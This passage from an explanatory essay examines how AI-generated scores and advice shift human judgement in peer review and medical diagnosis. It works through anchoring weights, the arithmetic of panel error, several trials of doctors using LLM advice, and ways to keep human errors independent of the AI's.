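The estimated increase in acceptance of 3.1 percentage points is less certain. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. A paper had 3.8 reviews on average, so adding 0.14 points to one review's score raises the mean score by only 0.037. For that alone to produce the estimated increase, the chance of acceptance would have to rise by 84 percentage points for each point of mean score. This is implausibly steep as an average over all papers, since many are far from the borderline. Chance, more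 persuasive reviews or remaining differences between the matched papers could explain the rest of the increase.

Meta-reviews, the summaries that recommend a decision, may also be more lenient when written with AI help. Howell and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs that found this pattern.

### Ten reviewers and one AI score

A shared AI score matters more for a panel than for one person, because a panel relies on its members making different mistakes. We can describe how far a person moves towards the AI with a weight w:

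final score = (1 − w) × own score + w × AI score

The weight a person gives an AI's estimate runs from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they copy it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. They moved about halfway towards the AI's estimates, a weight of about 0.5. The AI was an image detector, not a language model, and it improved their accuracy overall. But in about 7% of the AI-assisted judgements, an expert abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

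Now suppose ten reviewers score a paper. Their own errors are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. They all see the same AI score, which is one point too high, and move halfway towards it. Each reviewer's own error halves, which cuts its variance to a quarter, but each also takes on half a point of the AI's error. The mean squared error of the panel's average is

(w × AI error)² + (1 − w)² × variance of one reviewer / number of reviewers

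| Who decides | Bias | Noise variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer without the AI score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One reviewer who has seen it | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ten reviewers without the AI score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten reviewers who have all seen it | +0.5 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| Ten reviewers without it, plus the AI as an eleventh vote | +0.09 | 0.083 | 0.091 |

Seeing the AI score makes every reviewer more accurate on average but makes the panel much less accurate. Without the AI, the reviewers' errors largely cancel, so the AI can remove little noise from the panel's score, and the half-point error it adds to every reviewer's score outweighs that gain. With these numbers, moving halfway toward the AI score helps a single reviewer if the AI's error is below 1.73 points, but helps the panel only if it is below 0.55. A trial that measures individual decisions can therefore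 show a benefit from advice that would harm a panel.

In the last row, the same AI score is added after the reviewers have judged independently. The score then has a weight of one eleventh instead of one half, and the panel is slightly more accurate than it would be without the score.

The reviewers' scores also move closer together, with their standard deviation falling from 1 to 0.5. A committee that takes agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore be more confident in a worse result. If every reviewer sees the same AI run, a random error in that run becomes a shared error. If each reviewer saw a different run, the random errors would partly cancel, but the AI's bias would remain. Errors affect a ranking only if they differ between papers.

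Human discussion can have a similar effect. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites a study of ICLR 2024 and 2025. Among reviewers whose reviews had received a reply from the paper's authors, 62.8% of those who had scored below the paper's average raised their scores, compared with 20.2% of those above it. But reviewers can come to agree within a panel without agreeing much more with another panel. At NeurIPS 2021, where two committees judged the same papers, the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

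### Asking for the human judgement first

The simplest protection is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they gave their own analysis first and could then revise it, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

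This trial is evidence against the idea that people always make better decisions when they form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. However, the AI scored 87% on its own, so following it usually gave the right answer. The trial also tested individuals, whereas independent errors are an advantage when an institution combines several people's judgements. A test with panels, and with an AI that is wrong in a consistent direction, would be more relevant to peer review or grant decisions.

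Recording the first judgement also shows what the AI changed. Among doctors who answered first, scores on the key decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. An institution that keeps both judgements can check whether revisions help and estimate the weight w.

The AI should also make its assessment without seeing the person's. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's supposedly independent list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 had probably anchored on the doctor's answers, so its agreement with the doctor was weak evidence that either was right.

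The AI can also comment on a finished human assessment. Zhu and colleagues describe a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which a language model gave optional feedback on about 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received it, 27% updated their reviews. The updated reviews were 80 words longer, and assessors found them more informative. These results concern the quality of the written reviews and don't show that the scores became more accurate.

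### Reasons, lists and ranges

An AI could also give its reasons without a score, as AAAI's review system did. The reviewer then has no number to anchor on, though a list of severe criticisms could still influence them. No study seems to have directly tested whether leaving out the score improves decisions.

The closest evidence comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three forms of advice from GPT-4, all of which included a diagnosis. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases. The last column shows how often they gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong. For the list, the AI's diagnosis means the first one listed. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

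| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first | +2.5 (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot errors. The last column supports this when reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with a single diagnosis, since radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with reasoning as with a single diagnosis. Reasoning may have helped more by persuading them to follow correct advice. GPT-4 was also right on one more case when it gave its reasoning. When the researchers kept only cases on which all three forms of advice were right or all three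 were wrong, the advantage of reasoning was no longer significant.

The list reduced doubt, although it might have been expected to increase it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. This is a reason for caution about showing a range of scores instead of a single number, although a range of scores differs from a list of diagnoses. No study seems to have directly tested the use of ranges for AI scores.

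A range based on repeated runs shows only occasion noise. To avoid misleading reviewers, it would also have to include the errors measured against a calibration set. For the grant applications that Gemma 3 27B scored, such a range would cover most of the reviewers' scale and be of little use to them.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Disagreement between AI assessments can show which cases need a closer look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a related idea with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, amber or red rating of the advice. Each rating was the average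 from three language models of different families.

Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so the benefit might not come from the traffic light alone. It also used the models' average rating, not their disagreement, and the same doctor made the decision either way. No trial seems to have sent cases with divergent AI runs to extra reviewers and measured whether the final decisions improved.

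We can still estimate how many errors such a rule would catch. The nine models in Kohli's study disagreed on 681 of 1,000 language questions. Their majority verdict was wrong on 280 of the 1,000, including 29 where all nine agreed. Sending every disputed question to a person would expose the other 251 errors, or 90%, but someone would have to check more than two-thirds of the questions. A narrower rule, such as checking only close votes, would save work but miss more errors.

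Repeated runs of one model would probably reveal far fewer errors, because the runs tend to make the same mistakes. An institution that sends cases to extra reviewers when the runs disagree therefore also needs to send them a random sample of the cases on which the runs agree. The extra reviewers should judge both kinds of case before they see the AI's score or learn why they received the case, so that their errors remain independent of the AI's.
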